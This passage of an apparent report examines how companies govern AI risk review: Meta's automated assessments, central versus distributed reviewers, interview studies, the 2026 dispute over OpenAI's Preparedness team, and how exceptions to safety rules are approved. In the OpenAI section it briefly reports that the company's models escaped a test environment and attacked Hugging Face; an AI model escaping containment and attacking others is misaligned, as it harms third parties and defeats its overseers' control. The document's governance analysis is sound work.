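Meta has gone further in automating its reviews. It aimed to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments that people had been doing, according to internal documents that the American broadcaster NPR obtained in 2025 and Fortune summarised in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025). The assessments to be automated included some on AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta announced the change to staff in March and began introducing it in April and May,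 according to heise online's *Internal documents*.

The documents described a questionnaire much like Microsoft's. A product team would fill it in and receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what the team had to do about them before launch. Meta told Fortune that it used technology for low-risk decisions and kept human experts for new or complex ones. It neither confirmed nor denied the other details. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought some automation could help but warned that automating too much would lower the quality of reviews.

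Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller reply in an interview covered by IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and insisted that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", but confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. Meta had looked for decisions it could write as rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, so that software could apply them. Anything the automated review flagged or the rules didn't cover would go to a person.

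Sherman and NPR's documents may describe the same system in different words. If an employee wrote the deletion rule and software applies it to a new product, Meta can say that a human made the decision, and a critic can say that no human looked at the product. For safety, it matters more whether the software recognises when a case is new. A photo app's product team might give ordinary answers to every question about storage and deletion, even though teenagers mainly use the app to rate one another's looks. If no question covers that use, the software has no basis for referring the app to a human reviewer.

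Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that Meta cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could handle routine work. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explains in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in the new system AI fills in forms, finds the relevant requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems. In most cases AI makes the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest questions. Meta wants manual review to be "the fallback — not the default".

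Protti reports better results but gives no error rates and doesn't say whether experts check every case or only a sample. Writing an assessment by hand is tedious, but it makes a team think about its product. If software fills in the form, the team may just agree with it. But software that checks code as engineers write it could catch a missing delete button months before a human reviewer would see the product.

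Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, covering all kinds of products, not only AI. That volume helps explain why it wanted automation. Even 20,000 reviews a year would mean about 385 a week. If software handled 90% of them, people would review about 38 a week, fewer than the generative-AI cases Microsoft receives. Meta hasn't published the share it has automated.

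An independent committee of Meta's board oversees privacy and product compliance and meets at least four times a year, according to Meta's *Privacy Progress*. At 20,000 reviews a year, about 5,000 would take place between quarterly meetings, so the directors must rely on managers to tell them which ones went wrong.

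## Central or distributed responsibility

Meta's directors depend on whoever reviews products between their meetings, and large companies differ on where those reviewers should work. In a central arrangement, one company-wide team interprets the guidelines for each project and reviews the result, while in a distributed arrangement each product group does this for its projects with its own staff. Many companies combine the two, keeping a central team for the rules and the hardest cases and placing specialists inside the product groups, as Microsoft does with its champions.

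An organisation chart doesn't always show whether responsibility in a company is central or distributed, because different people may write the guidelines, interpret them for a project and have the power to stop a launch. If a large central team writes the guidelines but can only give advice, the product groups still decide what to release.

### What each arrangement is good for

Suppose a company makes a dating app and a running app, and both teams want to store their users' location history. The dating app's own reviewer insists on hiding home addresses because of stalkers. The running app's reviewer thinks of her users as athletes and lets them publish full routes that start and end at their front doors. A central team that had already reviewed the dating app would be more likely to spot the danger, and it would remember the case when a third team proposed an app for dog walkers. Its members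 might also find it easier to object, since a late launch wouldn't count against them or their manager.

The running app's reviewer has some advantages over a central one. She knows that few users ever change the default settings, which a central reviewer might take a week to find out. She also hears about the feature at its first design meeting, when changing it takes an afternoon. And if her group is responsible for its own product, it can't assume that head office will catch problems.

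Review speed depends on staffing as well as structure, though people often cite speed as another reason to distribute review. If 12 projects a week reach a central team that can review 10, the backlog after six months is 52 projects, and a new project waits about five weeks. Moving the same reviewers into the product groups wouldn't clear the backlog, and a reviewer in a quiet group could no longer help a busy one. Distributed review is faster only if the company hires more reviewers or if people who know the product need less time for each review.

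*Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, an undated MIT Sloan Management Review article produced with the Boston Consulting Group, asked 12 experts whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI in one function. Half agreed or strongly agreed. The article also reports that 11 of the 12 wanted management to be both central and decentralised. That may overstate the consensus, because its chart describes apparently the same 11 people only as having mentioned centralised management.

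The experts' reasons differed less than their votes. David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation strongly agreed with centralising but wanted each function to apply the rules itself. Elizabeth Anne Watkins described a mixture at Intel, where a council from several functions reviews projects throughout their development and champions promote the principles inside business units. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising, arguing that applying the same controls to every project becomes a drawback when a project is complex, and that each unit should take the part that suits its expertise.

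Sonna's argument is strongest when the product is hard to understand, as a trading system can be, and weaker when the product is simple but the harm is unfamiliar. Any engineer can understand a running app's map, but it may take someone who has worked on stalking to see how the map could help a stalker.

MIT Sloan Management Review also warned that a central team without clear decision-making rights would have responsibility but no authority. A broad remit, such as every use of AI in the company, could make the team a bottleneck, while a narrow one could leave it unaware of risks elsewhere. These are the opinions of a selected panel, so they are more useful as claims to test than as evidence about which arrangement works.

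### Who could delay a launch

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Most were in the United States, and all did some responsible-AI work alongside product, policy or legal teams. Many had hardly any arrangement for this work, central or distributed. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work outside their official jobs. One said that raising a problem tended to prompt the question "Whose job is this?"

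Authority in these organisations often depended on rank. Several people thought colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had noticed ethical problems, but said more senior people made the decisions and were not open to scrutiny. A few organisations had started to set up review boards or create specialist roles within or across product groups.

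The researchers then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system regardless of any other consideration. Such a veto would stop more harmful products, but also more harmless ones. If ten people each had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless product, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would block it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that adopted the idea would need to limit the grounds for a veto quite strictly.

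For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, which helped them learn about the field but didn't let them observe launch decisions.

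Product managers held much of the power in these accounts because they controlled a project's time and money. Ethics staff who wanted a new dataset or a fairness test sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for it. Teams often consulted ethics staff late, for instance after training a model, when a serious objection would threaten the launch date. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president was willing to let the ethics team get in the way of a launch.

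One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team. He said a small team could not keep auditing every product, and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He added that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. He was probably right that a small team can't keep auditing every product, but his confidence illustrates a risk of self-review, because a team may sincerely report that it has no problems when it hasn't looked for them.

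Reorganisations weakened the supposed advantages of both central teams and embedded specialists. A central team can draw on past cases only if its members stay or write down the reasons for their decisions, while an embedded specialist has to stay with a product to know it. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics staff also lost relationships they had taken time to build with product teams.

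Both studies describe a period when formal review was less common. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had compulsory impact assessments that could send a sensitive project to a committee, and they mostly liked these assessments. Deng and colleagues found more such procedures in studies from 2023 onwards, so the older interviews are better evidence of what happens without formal authority than of how large companies work now.

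### What a review committee leaves undone

A later study, *RAI Advocacy* by Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, shows what changes when a company has a committee that can block a release. The researchers interviewed 22 people who described themselves as advocates for responsible AI. Sixteen worked at one large technology company, which the paper doesn't name. Two of the researchers also worked there, and both list Microsoft as their affiliation. Only eight of the 22 advocates had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the rest raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary work.

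The committee gave these advocates requirements they could cite. One said a product had to "meet this minimum bar, or you cannot ship". Another said that written policies reduced the burden of arguing for the work each time. These advocates had much more authority than most of the people interviewed in 2019 described.

Advocates still had to work out what the policy meant for each product. One found that teams sent to the company's general guidance came back with many questions, so it was sometimes quicker to spend an afternoon writing a page for a team. Others avoided the words "responsible AI" and talked about good design or what might go wrong in a year's time. Duran and colleagues conclude that this work is still necessary when a company has formal policies.

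Some product teams saw the responsible-AI (RAI) specialists as opponents. One interviewee had heard people worry that "the RAI people will not be happy" with a proposal, and wondered how the two sides could stop hiding from each other. A central team that can refuse a launch may therefore learn less about the product than a friendly colleague would. This is a good argument for the mixed arrangement, in which a team can ask an embedded specialist awkward questions before it goes to the committee.

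Relying on friendly colleagues means that the teams most likely to overlook a harm get the least help. One advocate mostly worked with people who cared, because working with those who didn't was so draining. Ali and colleagues had also noticed that ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent teams. This is an understandable way to spend limited time, but a compulsory review at least reaches those teams.

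Everyone in the sample had chosen to be an advocate, which makes advocacy look important. Duran and colleagues also didn't set out to interview the product managers these advocates talked to, some of whom might say that the committee would have caught the same problems without an advocate.

### One charter for more than 50 businesses

Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a far more distributed company. It had more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality, and each had its own data systems and could decide which AI to use. Five of the nine authors list the luxury-goods group LVMH as their employer. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents, but they don't report how many people took part.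 The company chose which AI systems they examined, favouring those that were widely used or high-risk, such as software for recommending products or choosing whom to advertise to.

The group had a responsible-AI charter with principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. The charter formally applied to every unit, but the group was still developing central ways to check compliance. Units interpreted the charter according to their own priorities and sense of the risks, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local champions. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated models, while others measured only performance. Technical staff had tools for testing fairness but were often unsure which measure mattered for a particular use.

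Local interpretation can be sensible. If two countries have different rules on consent, the same shopping app might need to ask for permission differently in each. It is harder to defend one unit checking whether its recommendations work equally well for men and women while another checks only whether they increase sales. The company needed a way to tell a justified local difference from a lower standard, and a charter of broad principles didn't provide one.

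Problems also tended to stay within the unit where they arose. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group. More than half of the AI systems in use had been developed partly at group level, so a fault found in one unit could easily have affected others.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend combining central and distributed responsibility. Every unit would follow a few minimum practices, such as documenting its models. A central group would supply tools, training and a way to report problems, and the units would do their own reviews. They argue that this would avoid both the bottlenecks of central control and the gaps of full independence, but they didn't measure whether it produced better decisions. Their evidence comes from a company whose charter was largely advisory. It shows how unevenly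 businesses can apply central principles that nobody enforces, but it provides little evidence about a central team that can block a launch.

### Authority is easier to study than safety

Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who has authority, because people can describe decisions they took part in. For example, a reviewer might say that she had to ask a product manager to pay for a fairness test. Similar accounts from several people make a pattern more believable.

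Interviews reveal much less about whether the released products were safe. A reviewer who was overruled may have been wrong about the danger, and everyone may have approved a product without noticing a fault. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues had no direct access to code or system data, and the three other studies didn't test products either. The four studies therefore can't show whether central or distributed review leads to fewer harmful launches.

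A company could compare central and distributed review itself by taking a random sample of features that went through each and asking outside testers to look for serious faults, without telling them who had reviewed what. The comparison could mislead, because central teams usually get the riskiest projects, so the products they review might have more faults even if their reviews are better. A reorganisation would allow a fairer test, since the company could compare similar products from the same group before and after the change.

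### Swinging between the two

Such opportunities seem to arise fairly often. The researcher who told Moharana and colleagues that technology companies "pendulum swing" between central and distributed responsibility had seen one company break up part of a central team and create "little mini versions" of it in individual products. The history of Google's Responsible Innovation team looks similar, but it may not be an independent example, because most of the people who wrote the interview study worked at Google.

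The swings may occur because the drawbacks of each arrangement appear at different times. Every product manager notices when a central queue delays a launch, so there is constant pressure to move reviewers closer to the products. Inconsistent reviews may go unnoticed until two products treat the same problem differently and a journalist or regulator asks why, which would give leaders a reason to centralise again. None of the studies tested this explanation.

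### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A 2026 dispute over OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company has moved toward central or distributed responsibility. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. A few weeks earlier, its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

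OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article on 18 August and admitted the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

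Both accounts describe separate leads for separate risks, so the disagreement is partly about whether such a group still counts as a team. OpenAI's version is a mixed arrangement, though it divides the work by type of danger instead of by product. Constantin concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. Jain might have one, if the leads bring her their evidence and she has time to compare it.

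Risks need to be assessed together because they can combine. A model might be moderately good at hacking and moderately good at improving itself, and each lead might reasonably decide that it was safe enough. Somebody would still have to assess what it could do with both abilities. OpenAI's short statement doesn't cover who does this, who can delay a release, or whether the leads work from shared records. An outsider would need that information to judge whether the new arrangement is weaker than the old one.

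The reporting line could also weaken the safety team's independence. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) had reported in July that Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president. Safety staff may learn about a model earlier if they work alongside the people building it. But if one executive is responsible both for producing better models and for finding reasons to hold them back, safety work could lose out when the two conflict.

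David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He argued in an essay for The Atlantic that moving so quickly from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he had previously led transparency work on the safety team and thought OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

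Robinson is one former employee with a strong opinion, but he saw many launches closely in his job. If he is right about the pace, OpenAI's reviewers would be short of time whether they worked in one team or several.

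## Who may approve an exception, and on what terms

Some projects will fail a rule shortly before launch, however a company arranges its reviewers, and someone has to decide whether they may go ahead. An exception allows one project to go ahead without meeting a rule, while the rule stays in force. A company can also release the same product without granting an exception, by reading the rule so narrowly that the project passes, changing the rule, or deciding that the rule never covered the project.

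### A dictation tool that misses its target

Suppose a company's fairness rule for speech products allows a gap of at most three wrong words per hundred between the best-served and worst-served accents. Two weeks before launch, a new dictation tool gets five words in a hundred wrong for the best-served speakers and nine for Scottish speakers, a gap of four. A Scottish doctor would have to correct 27 words in a 300-word letter, compared with 24 if the tool had only just met the rule. The example and its figures are invented.

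The product team might first ask what counts as a wrong word. The tool sometimes writes "going to" when a speaker says "gonna", and the testers counted this as a mistake. If the rule is meant to let everyone dictate a usable letter, harmless differences like this arguably shouldn't count, and without them the gap might fall below three. This interpretation is reasonable, provided that reviewers will read the rule the same way for the next speech product, even if that product then fails.

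The team could also question the evidence. If the testers used 2,000 words from each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 words in a hundred. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 5.6, and the real range is probably wider, because the formula treats every word as a separate test when mistakes tend to cluster in particular speakers. The tool may therefore meet the rule after all. Someone has to decide whether a product passes unless the company is sure that it fails, or fails unless the company is sure that it passes. The lenient reading has an awkward side effect, since a team that tests fewer words gets a wider range and a better chance of passing.

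A team can also call the launch a "preview" and argue that the rule covers only finished products. This argument is reasonable if the company always planned to give the tool to 50 of its own employees first. It is much less convincing if the team thought of the label after seeing the results and anyone can download the tool. A good test is whether the company would have said the same thing about the rule before it knew the results.

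The company could also raise the permitted gap to five for all speech products. This may be reasonable, for instance if the people who wrote the rule had short voice commands in mind and no product can meet it for long dictation. Such a change is a revision, and the next team also benefits from it. But if, a month after the launch, the company lowers the limit to three again, it has in effect granted an exception, even if it calls the change a revision.

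In the remaining case, a vice president lets the tool launch even though everyone agrees that the rule applies, that the tool fails it, and that the limit should stay at three.

| Decision | Test | What it means for the next speech product |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Will reviewers read the rule this way again, even when it counts against a launch? | The same limit, with the same way of counting mistakes |
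| Exclusion from scope | Would the company have given this answer before it saw the results? | The same limit, unless the product is also a genuine preview |
| Revision | Does the new wording bind every later project? | A limit of five |
| Exception | Does the rule cover the project, does the project fail it, and does the rule still bind everyone else? | The same limit of three |

The company could avoid all four decisions by not selling the tool in Scotland. The rule would then have few Scottish speakers to protect, and the tool might meet it for the remaining accents. But the doctor would have no new tool, which may be worse for her than 27 corrections. The best argument for allowing exceptions is that rules sometimes give bad results in cases their writers didn't foresee.

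### What a complete exception contains

An exception for the dictation tool could be a single page, as long as it covers the following:

- The rule and the size of the miss. The limit is three wrong words in a hundred, and the measured gap is four.
- The reason. The tool that the company sells now gets 14 words in a hundred wrong for Scottish speakers, so a delay would leave them worse off.
- Substitute safeguards. The company tells customers about the gap, gives users a quick way to correct repeated mistakes, and pays for more Scottish recordings.
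- A named approver. The vice president for speech products signs in her own name.
- An end date. After 30 April, the company may not sell the tool to new customers unless it meets the rule or somebody grants a new exception.
- A record that others can inspect. The central review team files the request, the results and its own advice where other teams and auditors can read them.

The procedure that the US General Services Administration recommends for accessibility exceptions has most of the same parts.

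The reason is the part of an exception request most likely to be uninformative. "We would miss the launch date" is true of nearly every request, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell good requests from bad ones. A useful reason explains why launching later or on a smaller scale would be worse, and for whom. The comparison with the old tool does this, and a reviewer can check it.

Substitute safeguards should help the people who bear the extra risk. More testing on accents the product already handles well would improve it, but would not help the Scottish doctor.

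People who had no part in the decision rely on the record. When a team with a gap of six asks for the same treatment, reviewers need to know that the dictation tool got its exception because it replaced something worse. Without that reason on file, they can see only that the company once let a product miss the limit.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

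Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more research. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release.

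The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

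The framework has no separate procedure for exceptions, and its wording means that OpenAI may never need one. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the advisory group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the release could be an exception to the rule, or the chief executive could simply have judged the safeguards sufficient. The chief executive makes the final decision on both what the rule means and whether to release the model, so nobody has to say which happened.

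OpenAI invites any employee to report a possible violation of the framework and promises to investigate. But an employee who learns that the chief executive has rejected the group's advice can't easily tell whether that is a violation, because the framework allows the chief executive to reject it.

OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, to major new agents (including those used only inside the company), and to some changes to existing models, such as releasing the weights. If it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group makes the final decision. The group has less formal authority over the outcome of the process.

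OpenAI approves revisions to its framework the same way it approves releases. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the leaders decide. A leader who doesn't want to be seen overruling the group on one model could use the same authority to change the rule for all models, although that would be more visible because OpenAI publishes the framework.

One clause in OpenAI's framework comes close to an exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Because the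 lower level would apply to a whole area of capability, this is a revision with its conditions written in advance. It includes a reason, a minimum level of protection and a public record, which is more than the framework requires when leaders reject advice about one model. But it has no end date, so OpenAI wouldn't have to raise its safeguards again if the other developer improved.

The framework's strictest rule is already relevant. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold, and still referred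 readers to the 2025 framework.

Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It therefore needed an exception only if it continued development before specifying them. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra's release along with the rating, but an outsider would need to know when the company settled the standard and what work on the model continued before then to tell whether it needed an exception.

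No executive can waive a legal duty. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that explains how its practices match legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's leaders are free to make exceptions to those extra practices. However, California requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under the act, so an informal exception to one of these frameworks could break the law.

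### What Microsoft asks for when a product falls short

The fairness goal on quality of service in Microsoft's 2022 Standard doesn't forbid a launch that misses the team's own target. Once the dictation tool's team has reconsidered the design, and recorded and disclosed the remaining gap of four, it has met the requirements and doesn't need an exception.

Microsoft probably had good reasons not to let a missed target block a launch, since doing so would give teams an incentive to set easy targets. The drawback is that customers may learn about a missed target that nobody senior agreed to accept.

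Two other goals come closer to an exception procedure. They concern people's ability to oversee an AI system and to understand output that they use to make decisions. If a system misses its release criteria for either goal, Microsoft tells the team to consult the reviewers named in its impact assessment and write a plan for "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed". For sensitive uses, the team must also consult the Office of Responsible AI. The plan amounts to a set of substitute safeguards, but the requirement names nobody who must approve it. It also sets no deadline for closing the gap, although a separate requirement partly makes up for this by having teams review the impact assessment at least once a year and before each new release stage.

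The table compares the two documents with the parts of a complete exception.

| | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Microsoft's Standard, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate exception procedure | None | None in the goals on accountability, transparency and quality of service |
| Rule and size of the miss | Reports on the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk | Release criteria and test results |
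| Reason | The advisory group explains its advice, and OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major releases | The team records "justifiable factors" behind a fairness gap |
| Substitute safeguards | The group can propose them, but leaders need not accept | A plan for managing the gap, for two of the goals |
| Approver | The chief executive or a designee | Reviewers are consulted, but the plan has no named approver |
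| End date | None | None, though the impact assessment needs a yearly review |
| Record | The group's decision and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary, and public versions may leave things out | The team files the plan, and customers receive information about fairness gaps |

Microsoft has since rewritten its Standard, so the right-hand column may no longer describe what its teams do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a summary of the new version, describes core requirements that "always apply" and doesn't mention exceptions. That phrase doesn't rule out exceptions, since a team only needs one from a rule that applies to it.

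The most useful difference between the columns is in the approver's row. OpenAI makes clear who is responsible for the final decision but asks that person for little paperwork. Microsoft's 2022 rules ask for more paperwork about the gap but leave it less clear who accepted it.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic assigned the decision differently, in policies they have since replaced. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 listed several internal councils that might approve the plan for a model that had reached a warning threshold, but did not specify which would decide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". If they decided to release a model, they had to inform the board before the release.

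Exception procedures don't seem to be a standard part of frontier AI safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies nine features that many policies share. They include oversight from inside and outside the company and a process for updating the policy, but not a process for departing from it. Developers may have thought that a published exception procedure would look like a loophole. But without one, leaders can still depart from the policy, and they don't have to give a reason or set an end date.

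### Exceptions for a customer

Some exceptions are for customers rather than product teams. Anthropic's usage policy restricts how customers may use its Claude models. In June 2024, the company announced contractual exceptions that allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy's other restrictions still applied, including those on disinformation, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking.

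Anthropic's terms for these agencies are exceptions as this report uses the word, because the policy covers the agencies' work, would otherwise forbid it, and still forbids it for everyone else. If Anthropic gave the same terms to any agency that met a published list of conditions, that would be closer to a revision of the policy.

Anthropic published the rule and the general reason, which is more than most companies disclose about exceptions. It also required that the contract's restrictions and the available safeguards be adequate, in its judgement, to limit the harms that the policy was meant to prevent. The announcement did not name the person who makes that judgement or give an end date for the exceptions, though individual contracts may do so.

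An exception for a customer is harder to supervise than one for a product. The company that sells the dictation tool can measure the accent gap again in April. A developer whose model runs on an intelligence agency's computers may not be able to see what analysts ask the model, so the developer has to rely on the contract, the agency's lawyers, and any technical limits it built in beforehand. The exception is also harder to end, because the agency may depend on the model by then. Both problems are reasons to agree on an end date and a right to inspect before the work starts.

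### The case for senior leaders

At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, exceptions to both the accessibility and the responsible-AI guidelines go to senior leaders. Leaders can consider things that a reviewer can't. The reviewer of the dictation tool sees a gap of four and a limit of three. The vice president also knows that the old tool is worse, that a hospital group is about to renew its contract, and that another division has recordings of Scottish speakers that it could share. She can order that division to share the recordings, which a reviewer could only request.

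Senior approval also gives outsiders someone to question. If the tool puts the wrong dose in a patient's letter, a regulator can ask the vice president why she accepted the gap. A committee is harder to question, and it is unfair to blame a junior analyst who couldn't have delayed the launch.

The effort of requesting an exception may also discourage weak requests. If a team needs four days to prepare a request and three days to fix the fault, it will probably fix the fault. But this deterrent depends on how long the repair takes, not on how much danger the fault poses to users. A team with a flagship product and a six-week repair will probably do the four days of paperwork even if the fault is serious, while a small team with a harmless fault may give up. The effort also fails to screen out weak requests if teams have an easier way to get the same result. If a friendly reviewer will agree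 to call a launch a preview, teams will mostly avoid a demanding exception procedure.

### The case against them

One objection is that the vice president is also responsible for meeting the launch date. Her bonus and reputation may depend on it, and the Scottish doctor has no part in the decision. Even if she is honest, she may be reluctant to delay and give the argument for launching slightly too much weight. Ali and colleagues heard of this kind of reluctance among vice presidents.

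This objection is weaker for leaders with broader responsibilities. A chief executive oversees many launches and can more easily accept a delay to one. But a chief executive also has less time, and has the same conflict of interest as a more junior leader when the exception concerns the year's most important product.

Leaders may also see only a summary. The product team could truthfully write that accuracy is "within four points across all accents", which sounds good, while the reviewer would write that Scottish speakers get almost twice as many wrong words as the best-served group. A vice president with ten minutes will probably decide based on whichever sentence she reads. OpenAI reduces this problem by having its advisory group send leaders its recommendation with the reasons and any risks. It would help more if leaders had to confirm that they had read them.

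The number of exception requests affects how carefully senior leaders can review them. Microsoft reviews nearly 2,500 generative-AI cases a year. If 2% of those led to a request, senior leaders would get about one a week and could study it properly. If 20% did, they would get almost ten a week, and someone would soon start approving them in batches. A company with this many requests may have a bad rule, and it should consider revising the rule before appointing more approvers.

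The alternative is to let the central review team grant exceptions. Its members know the rule and the earlier cases, and they aren't responsible for the launch. But they get the blame if a product causes harm and little credit if it does well, so they may refuse too often. They also can't reassign money or staff to fix the fault. And if they could waive the rules they enforce, product teams would have a strong reason to keep pressing them until they gave in.

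It would probably be better to divide the decision. The central team would have the final say on whether a project meets the rule, and senior leaders would decide whether it may launch if it doesn't. The vice president could still release the dictation tool, but she would have to write that it fails the rule and that she is releasing it anyway. She couldn't treat a gap of four as three. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders decide both questions. Its advisory group could take over deciding whether a project meets the rule without gaining the power to block a release.

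### Making approval harder to abuse

A second signature is the simplest safeguard, provided the signer isn't responsible for the launch. Suppose two people would each approve 30% of bad requests. If they judge independently, both will approve only 9% of them. If the second person always follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. The second person should therefore see the evidence before learning what the first decided.

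OpenAI evidently considered the main drawback of requiring a second signatory, who could block a launch by doing nothing. A deadline would prevent this. For example, the second signatory might have five working days to sign or object in writing, after which the request would go to someone more senior. The company would still get an answer within a week or so.

Another proposal is to notify the board. OpenAI's board committee can ask for information about any decision, but the framework doesn't require leaders to tell it each time they reject the advisory group's advice, so directors may not know when to ask. Automatic notices would solve that, and would be manageable if limited to cases in which leaders overruled their reviewers. For models with downloadable weights, the notice has to arrive before the launch, as Anthropic's 2024 policy required, because the board can't recall downloaded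 copies the way it can withdraw a chatbot.

Boards are less suited to approving exceptions for ordinary products. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, one level below the board, holds oversight meetings quarterly, so even there a team might wait three months for a decision on a product that works less well for some accents. Directors could review a yearly list of such exceptions and ask about the unusual ones.

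An exception that expires automatically can't continue just because everyone has forgotten it. When it expires, the team has to come back and explain why it still hasn't fixed the fault. But leaders may not want to enforce the date. By April, hundreds of doctors may be using the dictation tool, and switching it off would hurt them more than the accent gap does. The date is meaningless if everybody knows that the company will never switch the tool off, so the example above stops only new sales, which puts pressure on the team while letting the doctors keep the tool. The company could also require a more senior signature for each renewal, so that a third extension is harder to get than the first.

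Publishing the number of exceptions would let outsiders see whether they are rare, but it could also make them look rarer than they are. If a company grants 20 exceptions one year and four the next, while the number of launches it excludes from the rule rises from ten to 40, teams may be avoiding the rule through exclusions instead. The company should publish both figures, together with the number of projects it reviewed and the number of exceptions past their end date. Interpretations are harder to count, because reviewers make them all the time, often without noticing. A company could at least count the cases in which a project failed a test and then passed it after somebody reinterpreted the rule.

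## Cases in which a review held, was overruled or was bypassed

Companies hardly ever publish such counts, but details of a few decisions have become public. The useful facts about each are the rule, the reviewers' findings, who decided and why, what record exists, and the company's reply. At least one of these is missing or disputed in nearly every case.

### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg reconstructed the decision from internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former employees. Insurance Journal reprinted the report as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

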